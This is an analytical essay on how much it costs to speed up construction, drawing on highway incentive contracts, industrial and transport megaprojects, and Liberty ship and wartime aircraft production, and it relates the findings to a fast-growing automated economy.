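The bottom row is a guess, because no contractor offered to finish in less than 20% of the days allowed, and Bajari and Lewis treat anything faster as impossible. The top row is also uncertain, because few contracts had user costs low enough to show what the first days cost. When Bajari and Lewis doubled α to test their results, the estimated cost of the A+B programme fell by almost half.

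At these costs, even moderate growth would justify the speed. Weekends, bad weather and other idle days add 0.6–0.8 days to each working day, so 126 working days take about seven calendar months. If the contractor spends money evenly over the job, the average dollar is tied up for three and a half months less. Paying 2% for that speeds up an economy's expansion if the economy grows faster than about 7% a year. If the cost is 8%, the upper limit, growth has to exceed about 27% a year. Both thresholds are far below the 80% a year at which the fast economy in the earlier example grows.

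### Slack in ordinary schedules

Caltrans engineers apparently expected A+B to remove padding from schedules, and some worried that large incentives would make contractors "genuinely accelerate construction". Data from Minnesota help show how much padding there is. Contractors there pay a penalty for each day they finish late and get nothing for finishing early. *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) uses 466 of these contracts, mainly for bridges and resurfacing, with an average price of $1.2 million and an average schedule of 37 working days. The state's engineers kept daily records of the hours worked, the weather and any delays.

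About 11% of the jobs finished exactly on the deadline. The amount of work the jobs turned out to need varied smoothly, so contractors must have adjusted their pace to meet the date. When a job needed more hours than expected, crews worked longer days, but not long enough to make up all the lost time. In an earlier draft of the study, *Incentives and Adaptation* (2011), crews that needed an extra hour a day to finish on time worked only about half an hour more.

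Contractors often had little reason to finish on time, because engineers tended to waive the late penalties once the road was safe to use and charged them on only 24% of late contracts. Contractors facing higher penalties were late less often. Lewis and Bajari estimate that doubling the penalty on an average contract would lower the chance of finishing late by about 20 percentage points, although they can't be sure that the penalties caused the difference.

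The engineers' diaries also recorded slack, an average of 65 hours per contract when the crew could have worked but didn't, compared with 356 hours of work. If the crews had worked those hours, the average job would have finished about 15% sooner without longer days or more workers. But contractors had another of the state's projects under way on 39% of their planned days, so some of the missing crews were probably working elsewhere. Speeding up one road might therefore have slowed another, and firms had less slack overall than a single job suggests.

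Lewis and Bajari estimate that finishing a day before the deadline would have cost the average contractor $128, although their fitted line for an average contract gives $328. Either figure is less than 0.03% of the contract price. They also simulated a contract that charges the contractor a tenth of the drivers' delay cost for every day of work. Working time fell by 19%, and contractors' costs rose by about $12,600, or 1% of the price. The simulation keeps crews and equipment fixed, so it probably overstates the cost of working faster. But it also relies on a straight-line cost curve that Lewis and Bajari fitted to jobs finishing on time or late, and the true cost of finishing far ahead of the deadline could be higher.

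These premiums are much lower than the 10–13% that the overtime losses Thomas and Raynar found imply for a similar time saving on a building project. This must be partly because road contractors can use up slack before they pay for overtime.

### Two jobs with large bonuses

On April 29, 2007, a petrol tanker caught fire in the MacArthur Maze, a freeway interchange near Oakland, and a section of the road above it collapsed. Caltrans estimated the repair at $5.2 million and allowed 50 days. It offered a bonus of $200,000 for each day saved, up to $5 million, with an equal penalty for each day late. Roads & Bridges reported that Caltrans awarded the contract on the day it opened the seven bids. The winner, C.C. Myers, had rebuilt the Santa Monica Freeway in 66 days after the 1994 Northridge earthquake.

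Myers bid only $867,075 because it expected to earn the bonus. It finished 33 days before the deadline, and the road reopened 26 days after the accident, according to ENR, a construction magazine. The bonus covered only the first 25 days saved. The state paid about $5.9 million in total. *Finished Calif. Freeway Nets Large Bonus* (Hartzell, 2007) reports an estimate that the job cost the firm $2.6 million. The firm said it would share part of the bonus with its employees, subcontractors and suppliers.

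We can't work out the crash premium from the $5 million bonus, because nobody knows what Myers would have spent on a 50-day schedule. But the whole job took about a third of the time allowed and apparently cost half of what Caltrans had expected to pay.

Much of the time saved came from shorter waits. The girder maker found steel in Pennsylvania and Texas, and the trucks from Texas carried two drivers so they could stop less often. Caltrans agreed to a more expensive type of girder that was quicker to make, and sent engineers to the workshop in Arizona with authority to make decisions on the spot. Caltrans also let Myers start before it had approved the detailed drawings. Crews prepared the road deck as each pair of girders went up, instead of waiting for all of them as usual. Hartzell notes that the site ran around the clock only for special operations, and that Myers itself probably never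 had more than 25 to 40 workers there.

Caltrans and Myers said they had not sacrificed quality, and Caltrans tested concrete from every pour. A year later, the East Bay Express reported that Abolhassan Astaneh, a professor of civil engineering at Berkeley, disagreed. He argued that the state had overpaid for a substandard repair, and that replacing the support beams would have made the structure much sounder and taken only four more days.

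Caltrans has also offered large bonuses on jobs that were not emergencies. In 2020 a related firm, Myers & Sons, rebuilt the Alemany Boulevard overpass in San Francisco in nine days instead of 18, according to the Associated Press' *Local Contractor Earns $8M Bonus for Finishing Job Early* (2020). The contract paid $1 million for each day saved, up to $8 million, which was more than a fifth of the $37 million job. The firm's extra cost for working faster is not public.

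### From roads to complex plants

Road repair is an easy kind of construction to speed up. Lewis and Bajari chose it partly because the designs are routine and rarely have to change, and they leave less routine construction to later research. Caltrans also kept some jobs out of A+B because an outside party might delay them. Builders of chemical plants can't avoid that risk. They have to wait for specialised equipment, connect thousands of parts from different suppliers, and test the plant until it works. A first-of-a-kind plant may also need design changes halfway through. Extra crews do little to shorten these steps.

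Ordinary plant schedules may also contain less slack. A highway department doesn't pay for the time drivers lose, so without an A+B contract nobody on the job has much reason to hurry. A factory owner loses sales for every week of delay and has probably pushed for a faster schedule already. If so, some of the cheapest time savings on the California curve are already gone, and a further 40% cut in the schedule would cost more than 2%.

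Once the slack is gone, a builder may need a different method to go faster. An A+B bridge project in Iowa cost $12.7 million, 14% more than the $11.1 million for the conventional approach. The Federal Highway Administration attributes most of the difference to prefabricated parts. Mass-producing such parts in a factory might lower that premium, which would be easier for an economy building thousands of similar plants than for one bridge.

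But such an economy would have to speed up most of its projects at once, and highway departments speed up only a few. Oklahoma used A+B on 127 of its 2,488 projects from 2004 to 2011, according to the Oklahoma Department of Transportation (2016). Bajari and Lewis doubt that faster schedules across all of California's road contracts would cause shortages, because the total amount of work would stay the same. In an industrial explosion, the total would keep growing, and there can be little spare stock. The girder maker for the Maze found the country's only supply of the two-inch plate it needed, so a second rush job that needed the same plate that week would have had to wait for more.

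## Industrial and transport megaprojects

Chemical plants, refineries, mines and power stations are closer than roads to what an automated economy would have to build, and people who study them tend to distrust haste. Edward Merrow, founder of the consulting firm Independent Project Analysis (IPA), writes in *Industrial Megaprojects* (Merrow, 2011) that schedule pressure dooms more megaprojects than any other single factor. He mostly describes owners who rush before the design is settled, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor who studies large projects, warns against that too. But in Flyvbjerg's data, projects that take longer go further over budget. Once the design is settled, building quickly may cost little or even save money.

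### Merrow's 318 projects

IPA evaluates projects for the companies that build them. It has data on 318 megaprojects, mainly in oil and gas, refining, mining, chemicals and power, according to Sankaran's *Book review* (2016). Merrow calls an industrial project a megaproject if it costs more than $1 billion in 2003 prices, or about $1.7 billion in 2010 prices. He admits the line is arbitrary, but results start to get much worse around that size.

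About 65% of the projects failed to meet their owners' business objectives. The book counts a project as a failure if it cost over 25% more than its estimate, ran over 25% behind schedule, or produced less than promised. Some failed projects still made money because the price of their product happened to rise. Smaller projects succeed more often. ABA Construction Forum Division 1 (2021), a construction lawyers' blog, reports Merrow's success rates as about 35% for megaprojects and 63% for projects under $500 million.

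Oil and gas production has the worst record. Merrow reports in *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects* that only 22% of these projects succeeded, compared with about half in other industries. On average, the failures went 33% over budget after inflation, ran 30% over schedule, and cost about 37% more than similar projects. And 64% of them had serious, lasting production problems in their first two years.

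Production problems like these would do far more harm in a fast-growing economy. If a plant can run steadily for decades and its future output is discounted at a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the first two years provide about 80% of its value. At an interest rate of 5%, they provide about 10%. A plant that runs at half capacity for its first two years therefore loses about 40% of its value in the fast economy, but only about 5% at today's interest rates. In the fast economy, this loss is worse than a 33% cost overrun.

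### How haste leads to failure

One of Merrow's cases is a group of deepwater oil developments. The company's chief executive had told investors when production would start, and the project staff thought the date was impossible. An ambitious vice president hired an inexperienced contractor and set out to finish in 70% of the usual time at 70% of the usual cost. The programme went billions of dollars over budget, and the largest project was four years late.

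The vice president planned to spend less than usual, not more, so he wasn't crashing the schedule. His failure is weak evidence of what speed would have cost if the company had budgeted for it. But Merrow also objects to haste more generally. He thinks every megaproject has a pace at which a team can carry it out successfully, and that if the business case depends on going faster, the owner should drop the project.

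Some data on planned schedules support him. Among oil and gas production projects that companies authorised from 2003 to 2011, those with more aggressive schedules tended to produce less than planned, according to *Taking a Closer Look at Why Projects Fail*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. Schedules were faster than those of similar projects in 54% of cases, close to the half one would expect. The underlying study compared the schedule at approval with the industry norm, so later trouble on site can't have made a schedule look aggressive.

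Lateness is weaker evidence against aggressive schedules, because a late project isn't necessarily slow. If a plant is planned to take 70% of the normal time but takes the normal time, it is 43% late and fails Merrow's test. Some of the link between ambitious schedules and failure must therefore come from measuring projects against their own plans. The production shortfalls are harder to explain this way, though an owner who is too optimistic about the schedule may also be too optimistic about output.

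Merrow thinks most of the damage from haste comes from rushing the planning before construction. In this stage, which the industry calls front-end loading, the owner works out what to build and how to build it. Merrow estimates that doing this well takes 3–5% of the project's total cost, or $60–100 million for a $2 billion plant. Owners often skimp on it to save time or money, and they approve megaprojects with less complete plans than they require for smaller projects. Merrow says in IPA's *Edward Merrow Reveals Why Megaprojects Fail in 'Project Manager' Magazine Cover Story* that teams who hurry this stage have to "give all the time back several times over" during construction and startup.

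Much of that time goes on rework, since one late change to a tank can mean redoing its foundation, the steel around it and the pipes that lead to it. The same problem affected a simpler kind of project, the YuanMo expressway in southwest China. Planners appraised the road before its technical design was complete, and its construction cost then rose by 24%, not adjusted for inflation. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016), in *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?*, also blame difficult terrain and geology, land acquisition and resettlement, so the unfinished design explains only part of the increase.

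A complete design can still fail if it starts from the wrong facts. Merrow uses the term "basic data" for the technical information a design depends on, such as what an ore contains or how much gas a field holds. He told ENR that errors in basic data cause about 30% of megaprojects to fail, and his study found that the engineering error rate had doubled since 2006. In one case from his book, a European company spent more than $250 million preparing a $7 billion plant in the Middle East. The company's local partner was supposed to supply the raw material but had not found any.

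AI could probably remove some of these problems. Merrow attributes much of the poor front-end work to a worldwide shortage of good project managers, which leaves teams understaffed. AI systems that can do engineering work could check every drawing and trace the effects of each change before construction starts. But physical tests would still take time, however many designers were available. The systems would need samples from the ground, and a new chemical process might have to run in a pilot plant for months before anyone knows whether it clogs.

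### What outsiders cannot check

IPA's database is private, so outsiders can't see which projects it contains, how IPA calculates the normal cost and duration of each, or whether the projects with aggressive schedules were also harder in other ways. The companies in the database chose to work with IPA, so they may not be typical. IPA also sells evaluations and training to owners, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that owners should prepare more carefully.

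The accounting firm Ernst & Young separately looked at 365 oil and gas megaprojects and found that 64% faced cost overruns and 73% faced delays, as Breaking Energy reports. These figures confirm that trouble is common, but they aren't directly comparable with Merrow's 65%, which excludes smaller misses on cost and schedule and includes production problems. They also don't show whether hurried projects did worse than others, so on that question we mostly have to rely on IPA's claims.

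### Slow projects and cost overruns

Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from public works, and he has published his methods and results in more detail. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, had cost data on 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. For 111 of them, they also knew the time from the decision to build until opening. They set aside the projects that took 13 years or more and fitted a straight line to the other 101:

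overrun (%) = 0.4 + 4.64 × years

On this line, a three-year project goes about 14% over budget and a six-year project about 28%. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points a year. The slope falls to 3.28 points a year when each region of the world has its own starting point in the model. Duration explains only 12% of the variation in overruns, so many projects fall far from the line.

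Flyvbjerg argues that long projects go wrong more often because they have more time to run into shocks, such as a recession, a change of government or a jump in the price of steel. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious shock is 10% each year. A four-year project then has a 34% chance of at least one shock, and an eight-year project has a 57% chance.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner (2021), in *Infrastructure*, blame rushed planning for the poor record of large projects, and advise owners to "think slow, act fast" rather than start building sooner. Politicians in particular like to break ground early, so that nobody can cancel the project later. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's main example is California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008 at an estimated $40 billion. The estimate later reached $100 billion, and in 2019 the governor cut the line back to a stretch between two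 inland cities.

*Different Cost Performance* (Cantarelli, van Wee and colleagues, 2012), a Dutch study of 78 transport projects, helps to show when the overruns happen. Flyvbjerg co-wrote it, and it uses his definitions. It found that overruns rose by 3.74 percentage points for each year between the decision to build and opening. It then divided this period at the start of construction.

| Phase | Average length | Average overrun, roads | Average overrun, rail | Effect of one more year on the overrun |
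|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to start of construction | 3.0 years | +17.6% | +21.5% | +5.0 points |
| Construction | 4.8 years | −2.9% | −6.9% | −0.15 points |

In the Dutch projects, costs rose before construction and fell slightly during it. Projects that took longer to reach construction tended to have larger overruns, but those that took longer to build did not. This seems to contradict the advice to plan slowly.

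But this preparation came after the government had committed to the project at a stated cost. Cantarelli and colleagues suspect that promoters kept the original proposal small to get it approved and then added to it, and that a longer wait gave them more chances to do so. On other projects, planners may have had to correct an optimistic estimate or pay for environmental protection. If planners had done this work before the decision, its cost would have been included in the estimate and not counted as an overrun. So the Dutch data fit Merrow's view that owners commit too early.

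They give less support to Flyvbjerg's argument about shocks, which should also apply during construction. But the construction estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The true effect of another year of building could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 4, which includes Flyvbjerg's estimate of 3.28.

### Do troubled projects just take longer?

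A project that runs into trouble usually takes longer and costs more. Suppose two identical tunnels are both due to take four years, but one crew hits bad rock and needs two more years and 20% more money. Plotting cost overrun against construction time for these tunnels would show overruns rising by 10 percentage points a year, although the slow pace did not cause any of the extra cost.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues measure actual durations, so their estimate has this problem. They consider whether complex projects might both take longer and cost more, but say only that their sample doesn't seem biased in this way. They calculate that each year of delay costs a $1 billion project $46 million, though some of that money may have paid for whatever caused the delay.

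The Dutch data allow a rough test of whether trouble explains the whole relationship between duration and overrun. If it did, the length of a project's delay should predict its overrun better than its total duration does. Length of delay explains only about 2% of the variation in overruns, though, while total duration explains 8%. Delayed projects went 18.5% over budget and punctual ones 10%, but with so few projects this difference could easily be chance. The test also misses trouble that planners already expected, because it would be in the schedule from the start and wouldn't count as delay. Cantarelli and colleagues call the causality uncertain and warn that shortening the preparation might only push the extra costs into construction. It might even increase them, if the public had less chance to point out mistakes.

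Even if the slope is entirely causal, it doesn't measure the extra cost of building faster, because an overrun compares the final cost with an earlier estimate that may already include that premium. If an owner budgets $1.2 billion for a fast build that would normally cost $1 billion, and spends exactly $1.2 billion, the overrun is zero but the crash premium is 20%.

### Chinese roads and railways

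This distinction matters most for China, which has built transport faster than richer countries. Ansar and colleagues collected data on 95 Chinese road and rail projects from 1984 to 2008. The projects took an average of 4.3 years from approval to full operation and ran 6% over schedule, compared with 6.9 years and 43% in rich democracies. But they went over budget by an average of 31%, not significantly different from the overruns on 806 projects in rich democracies.

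If each year added 3.28 points to the overrun, China's 2.6-year advantage should have lowered its overruns by 8 or 9 points. But Chinese overruns varied so much that a difference of that size might not have been detectable. Ansar and colleagues also couldn't adjust for project size or start date. Their Chinese data come from World Bank and Asian Development Bank loan documents, so the sample leaves out projects that China financed without either bank.

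The comparison suggests that a country can build in about 40% less time without larger cost overruns, though we can't tell whether the budgets already included a premium for speed. Ansar and colleagues think China built quickly by giving less attention to quality, safety, the environment and the people it moved off the land. They blame poor design and road quality for much of China's road death rate, which is more than six times Britain's per head. Vehicles, driving habits and medical care also differ between the two countries, so the death rate is weak evidence of harm from hurried construction. Their point about land is stronger, because a government that can move people quickly saves time that a richer democracy spends on consultation, and the people who have to move bear much of the burden.

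Some of China's advantage may therefore have little to do with construction methods. An automated economy that built in empty desert could save the same time without evicting anyone. If it built near towns, it would face the same choice between consulting residents and building fast.

### What speed costs at oil and gas plants

IPA calls a project schedule-driven if the owner is willing to spend more to finish sooner, for example on overtime or faster equipment delivery. Small industrial projects of this kind cost 5% more on average than equivalent ones and are more likely to have overruns and accidents, according to IPA's *Why Are So Many Site & Sustaining Capital Projects Schedule-Driven?* About a quarter of the small projects that IPA evaluates are schedule-driven, many of them only because someone noticed the need for the project too late.

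The definition depends on what the owner wanted rather than how long the work took, so it is less vulnerable to reverse causation. But IPA doesn't report how much time the extra 5% saved. Assuming spending is spread evenly, a 5% premium pays for itself if it shortens construction by about six weeks in an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 per year, or by more than three years at 3% growth.

Research in business strategy suggests that building larger facilities faster may often lower their cost. *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated the time-cost elasticity of 459 oil and gas investments around the world from 1997 to 2010, which is the percentage change in a project's cost that goes with a 1% change in its duration. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million. Only about 12% of the projects had reached the point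 where going faster would cost more.

If this is right, most of these projects were on the slow side of the U-shaped cost curve, where a shorter schedule saves money. This is surprising because oil companies have a strong incentive to find such savings. Perhaps many of them manage projects badly. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida find that larger firms, and those with more experienced managers or more research spending, compress schedules more efficiently. Or the estimate may partly reflect problems that made some projects both slow and expensive, in which case speeding up a trouble-free project would save less than $6.3 million a month. Either way, the estimate applies to modest changes from the usual pace, so it can't be used to predict what happens when an owner tries to build five times faster.

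Pacheco-de-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2008) had earlier studied what speed is worth to a firm in *Speed and Tobin's Q*. They used a model of the trade-off between lost revenue and higher building costs to estimate how fast each oil and gas firm was relative to the industry average from 1996 to 2005. They then compared the firms' speed with Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

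A firm that could complete its investments 5% faster than the norm, or about a month sooner, was worth $214.3 million more on average, but only when the speed came from the firm's own capabilities. The gain was larger at well-governed firms and often smaller at firms with a lot of debt. *The right speed and its value* (2015), by the same three researchers, similarly distinguishes firms that are good at building quickly from firms that merely hurry.

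The $214.3 million is a difference in the value of whole companies, not what a month is worth on a single project, and investors may pay more for a firm that builds quickly because it is also good at other things. But the distinction between building fast through skill and building fast by rushing is still useful for thinking about automated construction. If the fastest firms are fast because they know how to organise the work, AI systems could copy that knowledge to every site, which would shorten schedules without adding overtime or crowding.

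### Planning slowly in a fast-growing economy

In a fast-growing economy, adding a year of careful planning to a project forgoes much less growth than adding a year of construction, because planning ties up few resources. Suppose the owner has spent 4% of a plant's cost on design, in the middle of Merrow's range, and then waits a year while engineers check it. At a growth rate of 0.8, that 4% could have more than doubled elsewhere, so the wait forgoes growth worth about 5% of the plant's cost. If construction takes a year longer instead, with spending spread evenly, the delay forgoes growth worth about 49% of the plant's cost.

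This assumes that the economy has other factories ready to build in the meantime. If the plant makes something that every other factory needs, such as transformers, waiting a year for its design could delay them all. The owner might do better to start before the design is complete and accept some rework. Testing also reveals the most about the first plant of a new kind, so the pressure to start early would be greatest where Merrow's warnings apply most.

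Later copies wouldn't need the same wait. Flyvbjerg and Gardner recommend proven, modular technology partly because builders can plan it more accurately. Building many smaller plants might also help, since success rates in Merrow's data fall as projects get larger, but a small plant can still go badly wrong if its builder has never built one like it. The evidence on size is less clear for transport. In Flyvbjerg's data, larger bridges and tunnels had larger percentage overruns, but larger roads and railways did not. In the Dutch data, the smaller projects did slightly worse.

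## Liberty ships and wartime production, 1941–1945

Between 1941 and 1945, American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, plain cargo ships about 440 feet long, to nearly the same design. They could use what they learned from one ship on the next, whereas the builders of a one-off megaproject learn most of their lessons too late to use them. The first ships took about eight months each. By 1943 a typical one took less than six weeks. Shortening a project's schedule usually costs extra, but the labour per ship also fell, eventually by more than half.

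### From eight months to six weeks

The Liberty ship's design came from Britain, which was losing freighters to German submarines. In September 1940 a group of British shipbuilders brought drawings to the United States to order 60 ships, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. The US Maritime Commission, the federal agency that bought merchant ships, adapted the design for its own programme. Early in 1942 the President told it to build 8 million tons of shipping that year and 16 million in 1943. The combined target was 21 times what the yards had delivered in 1941, according to the US Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1945* (1945).

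Math Scinotes' *Liberty Ship Production Data* (2018), a blogger's tabulation of the yards' records, gives these figures:

| Year | Liberty ships completed | Median days to build a ship begun that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | 225 |
| 1942 | 542 | 60 |
| 1943 | 1,294 | 39 |
| 1944 | 728 | 51 |
| 1945 | 144 | 72 |

Most of the improvement in build time came in 1942. The average fell from 241 days in January to 71 in September, compared with the 105 allowed in the original contracts, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *More Liberty Ships* (1942). The Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942) reported an average of 56 days by November.

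The yards kept almost rigidly to one design. They built large sections on the ground and lifted them into place, which left far less work to do on the slipway. Most yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them, so workers didn't have to drill and line up thousands of holes. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, describes how the industrialist Henry Kaiser split the work so that each novice had to learn only one piece of it. To keep yards running all week, the industry began paying extra for a worker's sixth and seventh days instead of for Saturdays and Sundays.

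All this required new yards and many more workers. In 1936 only ten American yards could build ocean-going ships of this length. By June 1943, 81 shipyards were operating in the country. Employment in shipyards, including the navy's, rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to 1.72 million in December 1943. These employment figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*, which also has the best record of labour per ship. It groups ships by their order of delivery from each yard. The table covers the nine yards that had delivered at least 100 Liberties by October 1944.

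| Ships, in order of delivery from each yard | Labour hours per ship | Days from keel to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 1,067,000 | 205 |
| 41st to 50th | 663,000 | 59 |
| 91st to 100th | 540,000 | 51 |
| 191st to 200th | 396,000 | 32 |
| 291st to 300th | 384,000 | 36 |

Only four yards built enough ships to appear in the last two rows. Those yards needed about 1,043,000 hours for each of their first ten ships, so the later figures aren't low only because slower yards had dropped out. Hours per ship in December 1944 were 45% of their December 1941 level.

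Economists usually fit a learning curve to data like these: h(n) = h(1) × n^−b, where h(n) is the labour needed for a yard's nth ship. For the four big yards, b is about 0.27 between the first ten ships and the 200th, so labour per ship fell by about 17% each time a yard's total output doubled. Between the 200th ship and the 300th, labour per ship fell by only 3% and build times rose slightly, probably because the yards were starting to switch to other ships.

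The number of days taken to build a ship overstates the improvement, because the count starts when the yard lays the keel. A yard with strong enough cranes could build a whole deckhouse before that. The count also leaves out some work done after the ship was finished. According to Naval Gazing (2021), finished ships often went straight to a repair yard for changes such as different doors, to avoid holding up the production line. Labour hours are harder to distort in this way, though a yard could still lower them by buying more finished parts. By the 200th ship, labour hours had fallen by 63% and days by 84%.

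### The ship built in under five days

In November 1942 Kaiser's yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* four days and fifteen and a half hours after laying its keel. Maritime Reporter (2014) calls this a publicity stunt and adds that the ship needed another three days of fitting out.

The ship took much longer than a week to build. The least labour that the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded for any Liberty ship was 219,000 hours. Doing that work in seven days would take about 3,900 people a day in three eight-hour shifts, or 1,300 at any moment. By Hanna's rule of 200 square feet per worker, a ship 441 feet long and 57 feet wide has room for at most about 125 people on each level. Much of the work must have happened away from the slipway, and the yard had large sections ready before the week began.

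The Bureau gives 21 days as the shortest building time for any Liberty ship, so it must have excluded the *Peary*. The US Maritime Commission gives a minimum of about 20 days, at one yard. Three weeks is therefore a better estimate of the minimum than the *Peary*'s time, though even that excludes prefabrication.

### Hulls that cracked

In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a new tanker, cracked almost in two while moored in calm water in Portland, Oregon. Another of Kaiser's yards had finished it about two weeks earlier, two and a half months ahead of schedule. The *Schenectady* was not a Liberty ship, but Liberties had the same problem. Welded American ships suffered nearly 1,500 significant fractures during the war. Twelve ships broke in half, three of them Liberties.

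Math Scinotes gives the share of Liberties that cracked as 30%, while *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) gives about 13%. Thompson was interested in serious fractures, which may explain most of the gap. A congressional subcommittee reported in June 1944 that structural failure had destroyed only 5 of 2,570 Liberties.

Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, showed that the steel in Liberty ships became brittle below a critical temperature, which ships in the North Atlantic often reached. People had at first suspected the welders, many of whom were new to the trade. Riveted ships made of the same steel had much less trouble, because a crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of the plate, while in a welded hull it can continue into the next plate. Many cracks started at the square corners of the cargo hatches, where stress concentrates, and some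 of those corners also sat on a weld. Heavy loads and storms made the cracking worse.

The yards rounded the hatch corners, reinforced the decks and riveted straps along the hull to stop cracks from spreading. Builders of later ships also used tougher steel.

Working more slowly would have given the yards more time to notice the first cracks before they copied the fault, although it would not have changed the steel or the shape of the hatches. By the end of 1942 they had completed 544 Liberties. Repeating any design quickly carries this risk, and it would apply to a standard factory as much as to a ship. The advantage of a shared design is that engineers have to find the remedy only once, although crews still have to apply it to every copy.

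### How much did the yards learn?

Liberty ships became a standard example of learning by doing, the idea that workers and managers get better at a job the more they do it. Thompson doubted that learning explained as much as people thought. Earlier studies had lacked data on how much each yard had invested in equipment and which ships later cracked, so he went to the National Archives for both.

The shipyards were still under construction while they built their first ships, and Richmond completed some ships before its yard was finished. The number of cranes therefore rose along with the number of ships built, so a study that counts only ships will attribute productivity gains from the added cranes to learning.

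To estimate how much capital could matter, suppose that output per hour is proportional to A × k^(1/3), where k is capital per labour hour and A covers everything else, including learning. The exponent of one third is a common assumption, not Thompson's estimate. Doubling k then raises output per hour by 26%. At the four big yards, output per hour rose about 2.7-fold between the first ten ships and the 300th. A 4.5-fold increase in k would explain half of that gain in proportional terms, and a 20-fold increase would explain all of it.

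Thompson's conclusions became milder between draft and publication. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, a 1997 draft about the large Calship yard, he linked the gains strongly to added capital and lower quality, which left little for learning to explain. In the published version of 2001, he concluded only that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data, and that the yards gained part of their productivity at the expense of quality. So the 17% per doubling came partly from better equipment and from building ships that were more likely to crack, not just from practice.

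Fractures caused by hurried work are a real cost of speed that figures for hours or days don't include. If the risk of fracture rose as yards got faster, the steel and the hatches can't fully explain the fractures. But yards also welded more of each hull as they got faster, so it is hard to separate the effects of hurried work from those of a method that nobody fully understood yet.

The yards seem to have retained what they learned. Earlier studies had found that they forgot quickly, but *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson 2007) used better records and found much less forgetting, perhaps none. The knowledge may have been more in layouts and procedures than in particular workers' memories. However, it didn't spread easily between yards. The yards that delivered fewer than 100 Liberties generally started later, when there was more to copy, yet they needed 1,621,000 hours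 of labour for each of their first ten ships, about 50% more than the larger yards. One of them built only 11 Liberties, at an average of 2,261,000 hours each. Poor sites and management may explain some of this. But if slow sharing of methods was also a cause, AI systems that could pass one yard's methods to all the others would have saved a lot of labour.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

Aircraft makers also raised output greatly during the war. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) asks whether the pressure itself made them more productive. He uses monthly reports to the Army Air Forces covering 204 production lines at 61 plants, which made 83 models.

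The government sent orders to plants it expected to deliver, so comparing busy plants with quiet ones wouldn't answer the question. Ilzetzki shows that production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive during the previous year. Ordinary learning curves, including the one for Liberty ships, have the same problem.

Ilzetzki uses changes in demand that came from military strategy, which had little to do with how efficient any one plant was. In 1942 and 1943, for example, commanders wanted many more bombers, and later they wanted more transport planes. For each production line, Ilzetzki predicts demand from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. He then compares the change in that line's productivity over the next year with the change at other lines in the same months.

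When demand rose by 1%, output per hour rose by about a third of a percent within a year. The result is similar after accounting for the floor space in use, and also accounting for investment in equipment makes almost no difference. If the relationship held for large changes, a plant whose orders doubled would produce 26% more per hour, so it would need 59% more hours instead of 100% more.

For the same increase in demand, output per hour rose about 60% more at the plants already running the most shifts than at other plants. These plants couldn't easily add more hours, so they had more reason to change how they worked. High demand pushed them to switch from building each aircraft almost by hand to using production lines with interchangeable parts. They also sent more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism from rising as much as it did elsewhere. The extra shifts weren't assigned at random,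 so Ilzetzki can't rule out every other difference between the two groups. Older plants did run more shifts, but adjusting for age didn't weaken the result. Ilzetzki's later article in the American Economic Review reaches the same conclusion.

In the median plant, the average worker's week fell from nearly 50 hours in 1942 to about 45 from 1943 on, while output kept growing. So plants relied on longer hours until better methods arrived. They also had to wait for new buildings, since even in wartime floor space in use lagged spending on structures by about nine months.

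It is less clear that an automated industry could repeat the gain. Carmakers had used production lines for decades, but aircraft makers had never had enough orders to justify them. Much of the gain came because wartime pressure made a young industry adopt methods that already existed. A factory that AI had designed for mass production from the start would have less to gain in this way.

Ilzetzki's method also compares lines with one another, so it can't show whether the whole economy became more productive. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) apparently fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, or roughly a tenth in three years, according to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. The article argues that the attention to learning by doing has hidden the harm that sudden change did elsewhere. Both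 findings can be true, since a plant that makes one thing in growing numbers can improve while the economy around it loses output to conversion and shortages.

### Rushing one ship and repeating a design

Maritime Reporter gives the cost of a Liberty ship as $2 million at first and less than $1.7 million later, a fall of at least 15%. Nobody built the same ships in the same numbers at a normal pace, so we don't know what they would have cost and can't call this fall a negative crash premium. The 105 days in the contracts was only what people expected beforehand, so it doesn't provide that comparison. A slower programme might have saved on night work, new yards and repairs, but it would also have had fewer ships across which to spread the cost of its cranes and apply its lessons. We therefore can't separate the cost of hurrying from the savings from volume.

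To build the *Peary* so quickly, its builders had to prepare that one ship specially and concentrate people and cranes on it. The yards never made that pace routine. Build times for ordinary ships fell because the yards improved the whole process, and each improvement sped up work on every ship that followed.

Shorter builds also let the country get more ships from the same space. The yards completed 1,294 Liberties in 1943, or about 3.5 a day. At 39 days each, they needed about 140 under way at any time. At 225 days each, they would have needed about 800, with correspondingly more slipways and steel. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year, saving those 186 days would justify paying up to about 23% more per ship, if spending is even over the build. The yards saved the time while also using less labour per ship.

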